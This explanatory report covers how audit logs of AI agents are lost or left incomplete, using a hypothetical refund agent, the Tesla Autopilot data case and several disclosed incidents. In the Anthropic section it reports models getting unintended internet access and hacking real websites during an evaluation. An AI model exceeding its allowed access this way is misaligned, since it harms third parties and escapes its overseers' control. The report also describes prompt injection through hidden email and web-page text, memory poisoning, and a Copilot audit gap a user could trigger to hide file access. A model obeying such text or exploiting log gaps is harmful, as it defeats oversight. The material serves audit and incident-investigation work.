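# Retention, overflow and loss in logs used to audit AI systems

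## What do AI audit logs record, and how can parts of them be lost?

A log is a time-ordered set of records that a computer system writes about its own operation. Each record describes one event, such as a login, a payment or an error. Companies keep logs to find faults, trace break-ins and satisfy auditors. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, uses the word for any record that comes from using an AI system. These records include the prompts given to the model, its answers, reasoning and tool calls, what the tools return, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

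An audit is a later examination of these records, often by someone who did not see the system run and wants to know why it did harm. Some of the records may be missing. Some were never made because nobody turned on logging, while others were cut short because they were too long, dropped because they arrived too fast to store, or deleted on schedule before anyone asked for them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing or detached logs as a structural feature of the way organisations deploy AI agents, rather than an edge case.

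### One refund and the records it leaves

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses each step of a task and the surrounding software carries it out. Suppose an online shop uses one to answer complaints, and a customer emails that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the email, queries the shop's order database and calls a payment tool, which sends $480 to the customer's card, although the kettle cost $48. The shop's rules require an employee to approve any refund above $200. An accountant notices the error two months later.

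The email may have contained hidden instructions, the database may have returned a wrong price, the model may have made an error, or an employee may have approved the payment without checking it properly. The shop needs records from different points in the run to tell which of these happened.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how one common family of agents runs. When the email arrives, the software gathers context (earlier messages, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools) and uses it to build a system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. It puts this prompt and the incoming request into a message list and passes the list to the model. If the model's output is a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result to the list and passes the longer list back. The loop ends when the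 model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a maximum number of steps. The refund takes three passes, one each for the database query, the payment and the reply to the customer.

If someone keeps the message list, it is the transcript, the ordered text of one model session, including tool calls and results. People who use the agent may see only part of it. Pirch and colleagues note that the visible part depends on the channel, the configured level of detail and the program that carries messages in and out. A saved chat window is therefore a poor substitute for the transcript. The transcript is also only part of the record the refund can leave.

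| Record | What it holds in the refund case | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | The shop's instructions, the customer's email, stored memory | The shop; the model's provider, for a limited time |
| Model output | The choice of tools, the amount, the reply, and sometimes the reasoning | The shop; the model's provider, for a limited time |
| Tool call and result | The query and the order it returned; the payment request and its confirmation | The shop; the owner of each tool, such as the payment company |
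| Monitor's flag | A warning that the refund exceeds the price of the order | Whoever runs the monitor |
| Human approval | Who approved the refund, when, and for what amount | The shop |
| Network log | When the agent's server contacted the payment company and how much data it sent, without the contents | The shop, through its cloud host |

The approval should be recorded separately from the tool call. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing who authorised it, and a payment record has the same limit. A security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, requires a record of the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision; *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reproduces the requirement. Without the parameters, an approval that reads "refund, yes"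 would not show whether the employee saw $48 or $480.

Engineers often link the records of one task into a trace, which follows the task through several programs. Each step in a trace is a span, which *A²E* (2026) describes as an operation with a start time, an end time, a status and contextual information. Spans in one trace share an identifier, and each can point to the span that caused it, so a payment can be linked to the model call that requested it. In the tests reported in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a typical run produced between tens and a few hundred spans, and a representative run of an agent called SQLAssistant produced 64. Automatic safety checks appeared as separate spans in these runs.

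"Activity log" is the broadest of these terms. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines it as a record of all the inputs and outputs of an agent and of each of its components, including the filters and the code that interprets the model's text. Records from the interpreting code can identify the cause of an error. For example, if the model wrote "48.0" and the code dropped the decimal point, a transcript of the model's session alone would not reveal that the code was at fault.

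### Who holds what

The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies an AI system, here the company behind the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the shop. The provider receives every prompt but may not keep it for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for longer when it detected violations of its usage policies. Some customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the provider, with some exceptions, does not store their prompts and outputs after processing.

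A shop may also reach the model through a cloud host, which rents out computing and offers optional logging. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can deliver full requests and responses to storage in the customer's own account. This feature is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, so a shop that never changed the setting has no such record. The payment company keeps its own records, which the shop can consult but did not write. Users also hold some of the relevant information, and Ezell and colleagues mention account settings and the permissions users gave the agent.

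This scattering is inconvenient, but it lets auditors check the records against each other. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent sends an email and three separate systems record it: the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that delivers the message. If all three records show the same recipient and attachment, an auditor can confirm those details without relying on the agent's log. The shop could check its refund in the same way, by comparing the agent's log with the approval system's records and the payment company's statement.

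### Logging and monitoring

Logging is keeping a record, while monitoring is examining events or records to notice something, either as the system runs or long afterwards. Dubois and colleagues use the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, from a phrase search to a second language model that reads the transcript. They allow for scanning at either time.

An organisation can have either monitoring or logging without the other. A monitor that compared each refund with the price of the order could have stopped the $480 payment. But if nobody stored its decision, the shop could not show two months later that the check had run. The shop could also have kept a perfect log of the payment that nobody read until the accountant did. The EU's AI Act similarly covers logging and human oversight in separate articles, and *Agentic process evidence* stresses that keeping a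 log does not fulfil the duty of oversight.

Logging systems can fail, so they need monitoring too. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists watching for logging failures and unauthorised changes to logging settings among the jobs of operations staff.

### The path of a record

Scarfone and Souppaya divide log handling into generating, transmitting, storing, accessing and disposing of data, and they advise organisations to decide in advance how to handle errors in generation, transfer and storage. Records usually also wait in a buffer between generation and transmission, which makes six stages: capture, buffer, transport, storage, search and deletion. A record can be lost in whole or in part at any of them.

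Capture is the moment when software records an event. The simplest kind of loss occurs when no program captures the event at all. If the shop did not record database results, it cannot learn whether the database returned 48 or 480. Default settings produce many such gaps. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open tracing standard OpenTelemetry, recommends recording the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in each model call, but classes the messages themselves as "Opt-In". A shop that follows the recommendations without opting in to anything would know the length of the prompt but not its words.

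Truncation means keeping a record but cutting off part of its content. Debian's *span_limits.go*, a file of OpenTelemetry code, shortens any text that exceeds a configured length to that length. If the customer's email was long and the hidden instruction was in its last paragraph, a truncated record would omit the instruction and show only a harmless complaint about a kettle.

Sampling is deliberately keeping only a fraction of events or traces, usually to save money. It can happen at capture or later. If a shop keeps a random 1% of its traces, there is a 99% chance that it discarded the trace of this refund.

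After capture, a record waits in a buffer, a limited space in memory or on disk, until the system can send it on. Overflow occurs when the buffer is full and events are arriving faster than the system can store them. If a thousand complaints came in within the same minute as the kettle email, the logging software might drop the record of the payment call. The main alternative to dropping records is backpressure, which means slowing or stopping the agent until the log catches up. Choosing between the two is a policy decision.

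Transport carries records from the machine that wrote them to the place where they are stored. If the connection breaks, records pile up in the buffer, and an hour-long outage can overflow it just as a surge of complaints can. A crash loses records faster. If the agent's server restarts just after the payment, any records still in its memory are lost, even though the customer has received the money.

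Log storage commonly uses rotation, which closes a log file at a set size or age and later deletes or overwrites the oldest files. When rotation is based on size, a busy season shortens the period the logs cover. The shop might normally hold three months of logs but only five weeks after a December rush, too few to reach back to the refund. Stored logs can also be lost by accident. Zhao's example includes an hour of permission records that vanished when a firm moved its storage.

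During a search, a record can exist and still be of no use. The agent's log might file the refund under a session number and the payment company under a card transaction, with nothing to connect the two. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a reconstruction that fails this way, with unstructured logs scattered across independent streams. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on cyberattack investigations, distinguishes missing relationships from missing entities and missing attributes, and traces some of the missing relationships to software that wrongly filtered or merged records in bulk. Large content can also be stored apart from its record. AWS puts any request or response above 100 KB in a separate file and leaves a reference in the log entry, so a colleague who exports only the entries gets the reference but not the customer's email.

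Auditors cannot trace an event through records that have been deleted. The retention period is how long an organisation keeps a record before deleting it, and a record past that time has expired. If the shop deletes transcripts after 30 days and the accountant reports a problem after two months, the relevant transcript has already been gone for about a month. A legal hold, the duty to stop deleting records relevant to a lawsuit or investigation, protects only records that still exist when it begins.

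### Loss that leaves no sign

These losses differ in how much they remove, but whether they leave a mark matters at least as much to an auditor. AWS flow logs, for example, summarise the traffic through a network connection in intervals of about a minute. When an interval has no details to report, the record has dashes in place of the addresses, and only the code at the end shows why. AWS's *Flow log records* explains that NODATA means there was no traffic, and SKIPDATA means the system skipped records because of a capacity limit or an internal error. For the minute of the refund, NODATA would be evidence that the agent's server did not contact the payment company over that connection, while SKIPDATA would show only that the log has a gap.

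Even a marked gap shows only roughly how much was lost, because a single skipped record can represent several flows of traffic, according to AWS's *Flow log record examples*. The same page notes that when the system skips records, the customer's billing tool shows more flow logs than the service published. Auditors can use this difference as a cross-check, though it may not have been designed for them. A log entry such as "212 events dropped between 10:00 and 10:05" would be more useful because it gives both the number of lost events and the period in which they were lost.

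If a log doesn't mark where records were lost, a missing record looks the same as an event that never happened. Suppose the shop finds no approval for the $480. The agent may have broken the rule by acting without approval, or an employee may have approved it and the buffer dropped the record. The log is the same in both cases. Zhao proves that no sound rule can decide a claim from the available records if those records are identical in two possible histories, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. In Zhao's case of the lost hour, the correct verdict on the email is "undecidable", and reporting a violation would be an error. An auditor who knows about the gap can reach that verdict, but one who doesn't will probably blame the agent.

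Missing records do less damage to a finding that something happened than to a finding that it did not. One authentic record of a forbidden payment shows that the payment happened, no matter how many other records are missing. Showing that something did not happen requires a log that is complete for the period in question. Many of the findings people want about AI agents are of this second kind, such as that nobody approved an action, that no warning fired, or that the agent contacted no one else.

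A missing record can also hinder repair because it leaves unclear what happened. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent that pauses because it lacks authority looks exactly like a crashed one from outside, unless it leaves a structured record of the pause. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) similarly argues that when an action affects other systems, a missing record can prevent an accountable recovery. For example, if the confirmation of a $48 refund is missing, the shop has to guess whether to send the money again.

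Evidence that a record was lost has to come from somewhere other than that record. It might be a counter in the buffer, a gap in the serial numbers, or a line on the payment company's statement that matches nothing in the agent's log. As Zhao writes, "No field reveals an event that was never written." This is true even of a tamper-evident log, which is built so that people can detect later changes or deletions.

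## What does an incident investigation need from the record?

An investigation usually works backwards from a harm to its causes. Different causes leave traces in different records, so investigators need some idea of what might have gone wrong before they can tell which records matter. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this that draws on accident research in fields such as aviation. That research treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake.

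### Causes and the traces they leave

The framework distinguishes system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled its task. The agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly between options or carry out a good choice wrongly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't assume that models think as people do.

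One incident can involve a cognitive error, a contextual factor and a system factor. Suppose the shop's agent read a price of $48 as $480. The misreading is a cognitive error. It may have happened because the database returned "4800" with no decimal point, which is a contextual factor. It did harm because the scaffolding never compared refunds with order prices, which is a system factor. An investigator with only the model's output would find the misreading and might stop there, leaving the other two faults in place.

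Ezell and colleagues match each type of record to the causes it can reveal. User prompts and outside information, such as web pages, help to identify contextual factors, and scaffolding logs help to identify system factors. The model's reasoning, its actions and the metadata are relevant to all three kinds of cause, so losing them affects the widest range of findings. Investigators need some caution when using the reasoning as evidence, because the text a model writes before acting does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

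Some causes of an incident do not appear in the activity log. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. The company later suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. A transcript would show the flattery but not the changes. To see the changes, investigators need a change log, a dated record of updates to the model, its training and the scaffolding. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this log also cover safety filters, tool access and the approval of each release.

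Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information was enough to establish that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email and the reply, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a genuine request or had recognised it and complied anyway. The answer affects the repair, and to find it investigators would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning.

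### The first report and the full investigation

Complete logs contain personal data and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues would put only part of this material in the first incident report. The report would include redacted logs, the exact model and system version, settings that are safe to disclose, and a description of each tool and what it allowed the agent to do. The provider and deployer would keep the rest and share it if investigators asked. The rest covers the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the change logs, training details, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it (such as the contents of a shopping cart). In severe cases, investigators might also get the scaffolding code and direct access to the model.

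This arrangement works only if someone was already saving the detailed records when the incident happened. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping complete logs by default for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible where a customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement.

Sidhu and colleagues add that reports should come in stages, because facts emerge slowly. Their template links initial, follow-up and final reports through one incident number. Companies mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. If records are missing, a company can choose "unknown" instead of guessing.

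### A trajectory instead of a single event

One input and one output may be enough to describe a simple image classifier's error, but an agent's harmful action can depend on something it read many steps earlier. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and memory use that led to the harm. They based this list on consultations with 23 experts on attacks against agents, and it has not yet been shown to work in real investigations.

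An agent's memory is one example of why the sequence matters. An attacker might email the shop a week before the refund and persuade the agent to save a note that this customer is owed ten times the purchase price. The transcript of the refund session would then contain the note from the agent's memory but no sign of an attack. To trace the note to its source, investigators need a record of what the agent wrote to memory and when. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for a record of all memory reads and writes, and for the full contents of memory to be saved where the agent can change it.

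They also separate what an agent could do from what it did. The shop's design documents may require the agent to wait for approval above $200, but only records from the run can show that it waited. Similarly, a list of available tools is no substitute for a record of the tool calls, with their parameters and responses.

The table applies these demands to the refund.

| Question | Record that answers it | What its loss leaves unknown |
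|---|---|---|
| What information did the agent receive? | The full text sent to the model at each step, including memory and tool results | Whether the agent misread a correct price or accurately read a wrong one; whether the email contained hidden instructions |
| What did it do? | Each tool call with its parameters and result; the payment company's own record | Whether the model asked for $480 or other software changed the amount |
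| Who approved it? | The approver's identity, the time and the details they saw | Whether an employee approved $480, approved $48 or never saw the request |
| Did a monitor fire? | Every decision by the monitor, including "no problem found", and its settings at the time | Whether the monitor missed the refund, raised a warning that nobody read or was not running |
| Who else did it affect? | Searchable records of other sessions with the same software, tools or hidden text | Whether the shop made one bad refund or hundreds |
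| Which version was running? | The model version, settings and change log | Whether an update caused the fault, and whether a later one removed it |

An investigation needs a record of everything the monitor examined, because a log that holds only warnings cannot show whether the monitor judged the refund harmless or never examined it. It also needs the monitor's settings at the time. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations readjust their warning thresholds regularly and log each decision to do so. Without that log, an investigator who tests today's monitor on the old refund learns little about what it would have done two months ago.

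Finding other victims requires records about people, often thousands, who have not complained. Keeping these records conflicts with privacy, but Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data can leave logs with too little detail to trace an incident.

A detailed log can still be hard to use. Pustozerova and colleagues describe web agents whose logs record a click on a certain region of a page, but not that the region held the "approve" button. They also leave open how much activity before and after an incident an organisation must record. If an attack begins with a note in memory, the note may be written long before anything looks wrong.

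### Why the exact context matters

The context is all the text that the model can process when it produces an output. The model has no other information except what it learned in training. The shop may have kept the email, the order and its standing instructions separately and still not know what the model received, because the scaffolding selects, arranges and sometimes shortens this material before sending it. In a long session, the scaffolding may also have replaced earlier messages with a summary.

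Investigators cannot always rebuild the context later. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that manipulated text may exist only before or during the run. An attacker can put instructions on a web page, wait for the agent to read them and then restore the original page. A saved link would lead investigators to the harmless version. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want organisations to store the full context in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. This is harder for some deployers because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, they may have too little access to the context that users supply.

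### Why running the model again does not replace the record

If part of the record is missing, investigators might try running the agent again on the same task. A replay can test an explanation; for example, they could delete the last paragraph of the customer's email and see whether the agent still refunds $480. But this requires the record to contain the original email and everything else the model received.

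Randomness also makes an incident harder to reproduce. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, and a number called the seed sets the starting point of the random choices. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include both unless they are sensitive. Without them, rerunning the same input can lead to a different action.

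Suppose the agent makes the $480 error in 2% of runs. The probability that 50 independent replays all give the right amount is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so 50 clean replays would be weak evidence that the agent was not at fault. About 150 replays would bring that probability below 5%. A replay that produces the error shows that the agent can make it, but the original refund may have had another cause, such as an employee who changed the amount.

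Two months after the refund, the provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and the shop may have rewritten its system prompt. A model's name is not enough to identify the version. GPT-4o, for example, kept its name through the update that made it flatter users. Ezell and colleagues therefore say that reconstructing an incident could require the same model version and runtime environment.

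The data that the tools return also changes. By the time of the replay, someone may have corrected the price in the database, and the order will show that the customer has already received a refund. If the shop saved the original tool results, investigators can give the model those instead of live ones, which also prevents the replay from sending the customer another $480.

Replaying one component at a time can miss the cause of an incident. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, an incident can arise from how components interact even when each works as intended. The combination of tools, data and other agents may have existed only during the run in which the incident occurred.

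### Joining records from different organisations

Sidhu and colleagues note that partner companies, cloud providers and developers who build on a model may hold evidence, besides the shop and the payment company. They also cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An investigation may therefore begin with a complaint that gives a name and a rough date, which someone has to match to the right session.

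A shared identifier makes this much easier. OpenAI's users can include a conversation number when they report a problem, which lets the company find the matching logs. The shop could send its session number with each payment request for the payment company to store with the transaction. Investigators also need to know whose account the agent used. If it logged in as an employee, the payment company's record will show the employee's name, and the shop will need its own log to show that the agent made the request. When one agent passes work to another, Pustozerova and colleagues ask for a record of the full chain back to the person or agent that started it.

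Clocks that disagree cause subtler errors. Suppose an employee approves the refund at 10:00:00 and the payment goes out two seconds later. If the approval system's clock is five seconds fast, the combined record shows payment at 10:00:02 and approval at 10:00:05, so the agent appears to have broken the rule. Investigators can correct the times if they know how far apart the clocks were that day, or they can rely on links between events, such as an approval number that the payment request had to include.

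Evidence also changes hands, and a chain of custody records who held it, when, and what they did with it. This record matters most when the company under investigation also stores or extracts the data. Sidhu and colleagues would restrict access to monitoring records and log each time someone opens them.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Problems with identifiers and custody arose in a lawsuit over a car crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He looked away to pick up his phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. They wanted the data on what Autopilot had detected to show what part it had played in the crash.

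After the collision, the car's computer gathered this data into a package that Tesla calls a snapshot. It contained video and data from the car's internal systems, and the car uploaded it within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025), a news site that drew on the trial transcripts. Tesla's server confirmed receipt. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. Data marked this way usually stays in place until something overwrites it.

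The police kept the car's computers. About two months after the crash, an investigator took two of them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the unit with the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the inspection. An expert for the plaintiffs warned that switching on the unit could start automatic processes, including software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

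Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla supplied video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs but said it had no snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the company normally indexed each snapshot by the number of the car's Autopilot computer and the unpacked files by a trip number. Tesla said it could find neither number for this car and concluded from this that the car had never sent the package. The order states that the snapshot was on Tesla's servers all along.

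The plaintiffs obtained the computers from the police in August 2024. That October, a hacker working with them examined a forensic copy, an exact duplicate used so that the original stays untouched. Within minutes he found the data that the car had marked for deletion, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received it. This record, held outside Tesla's servers, disproved the company's conclusion. The plaintiffs were lucky that the hardware had survived, since an agent running on rented cloud servers may leave no physical device to search. The hacker also told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla's tighter controls would now prevent him from extracting such data.

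Accounts conflict about what happened to the server copy. Thadani and Siddiqui cite testimony by a Tesla software engineer that someone at the company had probably acted to delete it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she did not find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot.

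The recovered data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and that it planned a path through the parked truck. At roughly 62 mph, the speed reported in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Both sides used the data at trial. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The data could establish what Autopilot detected, but the jury still had to divide the blame.

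In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Stempel, *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce. The appeal was still pending that summer (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

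## Why are some actions never recorded, or recorded only in part?

In the Tesla case, the crash data existed but the company failed to find it. In other cases, a setting prevents the software from writing a record at all. Records can also be incomplete because programs shorten long text, strip out personal details or replace old messages with summaries. Any of these steps can remove the line that would explain an incident.

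### Eleven months without warnings at Anthropic

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, that are meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The classifiers can block an exchange, and a record of the flagged exchange normally goes to reviewers. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that for eleven months no exchanges were blocked and no records went to reviewers on its human feedback platforms, where outside workers talk to the models and rate their answers.

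The fullest press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use turned off both blocking and the recording of flagged traffic. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. In that time, roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

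An employee who searched for biological warnings from these platforms in, say, January 2026 would have found none, just as if the classifiers had judged every exchange harmless. Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, without considering the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed that February from "very low" to "low".

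Anthropic still had the raw transcripts of the conversations, so it could have another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people sent during the affected period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to obtain harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were about topics with both harmless and harmful uses.

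This is fairly good evidence that the gap did not hide much obvious misuse. It is weaker evidence about subtle misuse, because staff relied on Sonnet 5 to select what they read. The 30 random transcripts don't help much, since they were drawn from those Sonnet 5 had flagged. To estimate how many dangerous conversations it missed, staff would need to read a random sample of the ones it did not flag. The review also came too late to block an answer or suspend an account.

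If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, a search at the end of April 2026 would have covered about one of the eleven months. Old records also helped the company discover a different failure. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a newsletter essay, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

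On the feedback platforms, one switch controlled both blocking and logging. Turning off blocking can be justified, for example when testers need to see what a model would answer without it, but a record is especially useful at those times. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, argues that logging should stay on even when blocking is turned off. It also recommends regularly sending a known violation through each filter and treating the filter as broken if nothing happens. A daily test like this on the feedback platforms could have exposed the gap in May 2025. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar problems it does not know about.

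### The missing file names in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Anthropic's gap affected its own contractors, while a defect in Microsoft 365 Copilot affected the audit logs of Microsoft's customers. Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's documents and answer questions about them. When it uses a file, the customer's audit log should show which one. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that the log didn't always show this.

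In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman describes noticing that the audit log was unreliable while he was building a product that depended on it. He then found that a user could trigger the fault on purpose. An employee about to join a competitor could therefore have learned what was in confidential files without leaving the usual evidence. Because the fault could also occur by chance, a missing entry did not prove that anyone had tried to hide something.

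Korman describes the log as empty in these cases, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that did not capture the file's name. Unlike an empty log, an event without a file name still shows that the employee used Copilot at a certain time, and an investigator could then look for the text of the answer elsewhere.

Korman reported the defect to Microsoft immediately. When he returned for more evidence on July 10, Copilot's behaviour had already changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as "reproducing". He also could not provide a screenshot of a case where the fault had occurred by accident, because Copilot had shortened his chat history. On August 2, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on August 17 and that he could publish from August 18.

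Microsoft and Korman disagreed about whether to tell customers. Microsoft rated the defect "important" but declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. Its reason was that the fix would reach customers automatically. On August 14 it told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem. He argued that customers needed to know anyway, since some use the log to meet legal duties or as evidence in court. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

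Korman's argument is the stronger one for old logs. An automatic update can correct the entries Copilot writes afterwards, but it does not by itself fill in earlier ones. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 would need to know that a file name missing from the log for that time proves little. It is hard to say how many logs the defect affected. Korman thought any organisation using Copilot before August 18 had a real chance of an incomplete log, but he had no figures from Microsoft's other customers.

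After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot by asking it to summarise a document, and the new audit record listed the files it had used. More complete records can also have a legal drawback. The same article cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot consulted a file, the other side in a lawsuit may demand that file.

### Entries that hold no readable text

An entry can also show that a conversation took place without showing what anyone wrote. Besides the audit record of a Copilot interaction, Microsoft stores a compliance record in the user's mailbox. When Office 365 for IT Pros examined some of these compliance records, the preview field was blank, but the text was still there in a section encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. It was easy to decode, but someone who exported only the previews might have concluded that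 Microsoft had not kept the answers.

Coverage can also differ between the AI products that one organisation uses. According to Microsoft's documentation, a customer with auditing enabled needs no extra steps to log Copilot interactions, but audit logs for other companies' AI applications use pay-as-you-go billing. An organisation that sets up only the standard service may therefore have records of what its staff did in Copilot but not in another company's chatbot.

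### Text that exceeds a limit

Even when a customer has chosen to log full text, the text may not fit. Logging software limits the size of entries because a few huge ones can slow it down or fill its storage. Some limits apply to one field, such as the result of a tool call, and others to the whole entry or to the number of fields in it.

OpenTelemetry, the open tracing standard, shortens long texts only if an operator has set a maximum length. By default, it also limits each span to 128 attributes, or named fields. It counts the attributes it discards but not the texts it shortens, so the main clue that a text was cut is a length exactly equal to the limit.

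AWS moves anything above 100 KB to a separate file, which avoids truncation as long as the customer keeps both the file and the log entry.

Suppose the shop with the $480 refund caps text in its OpenTelemetry traces at 100,000 characters, to stay close to the 100 KB threshold that AWS documents. The agent searches for the kettle order by product instead of by order number, and the database returns 3,000 orders, each on its own 100-character line. A character of plain English text usually takes one byte, so the result is about 300 KB. The customer's order is on line 2,140, which begins at character 213,901.

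The software keeps the first 100,000 characters, which are lines 1 to 1,000. Two months later, an investigator can see that the agent queried the database and received a response. But the customer's order is missing, so the investigator cannot tell whether it listed a price of $48 or $480.

The message list that the software next sends to the model should contain a second copy of the result. If the trace also records that request, the orders appear in it after the shop's standing instructions and the customer's email. If those take up 20,000 characters, the same cap leaves only the first 800 orders in the second copy, fewer than in the first. Cutting the end of a message list generally removes the newest material first, which here is what the model read just before it made the payment.

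If the shop had turned on AWS's logging and kept the separate files, line 2,140 would be in one of them. Without those files, it would help if the software had recorded the result's original length. The investigator could then tell from an entry marked "100,000 of 300,000 characters kept" that two-thirds of the result was missing.

The investigator should also check at what stage the result was cut. If the agent's software shortened it before passing it to the model, the model never received line 2,140 and may have guessed the price. A complete copy of the database's answer would then mislead the investigator about what information the model had. The shop needs to record both the result the tool returned and the version the model received.

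### Details removed before storage

Redaction means removing or masking sensitive details, such as names, card numbers and passwords. Companies do this largely for privacy and security. When they redact at capture, they remove the details before storing the record, so investigators have no original to consult. By contrast, the redacted incident reports that Ezell and colleagues propose are copies, and investigators can still ask for the original.

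Anthropic left one incident out of the public version of its Risk Report entirely, an example of redaction at publication. Because the details had been stored, a Claude model with access to internal documents could still read about the incident. In a review that Anthropic published, the model argued that the public version could have included an abstracted account, according to The Next Web.

Redaction software often looks for patterns, such as any run of sixteen digits, and replaces each match with a label. It can easily remove too much. If the shop's filter replaced every amount of money with "AMOUNT", the trace of the refund would show that an employee approved AMOUNT and that the agent paid AMOUNT. The two entries would match even if the employee approved $48 and the agent paid $480.

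Identical labels also hide differences between people. If the hidden instructions in an email told the agent to pay a different card, both cards would appear as "CARD" in the log. The shop can instead replace each card number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same card always gets the same code, so an investigator can see that the refund went to a different card from the one that paid for the kettle, without learning either number. The shop must protect the key, because anyone who had it could try card numbers until one produced the right code.

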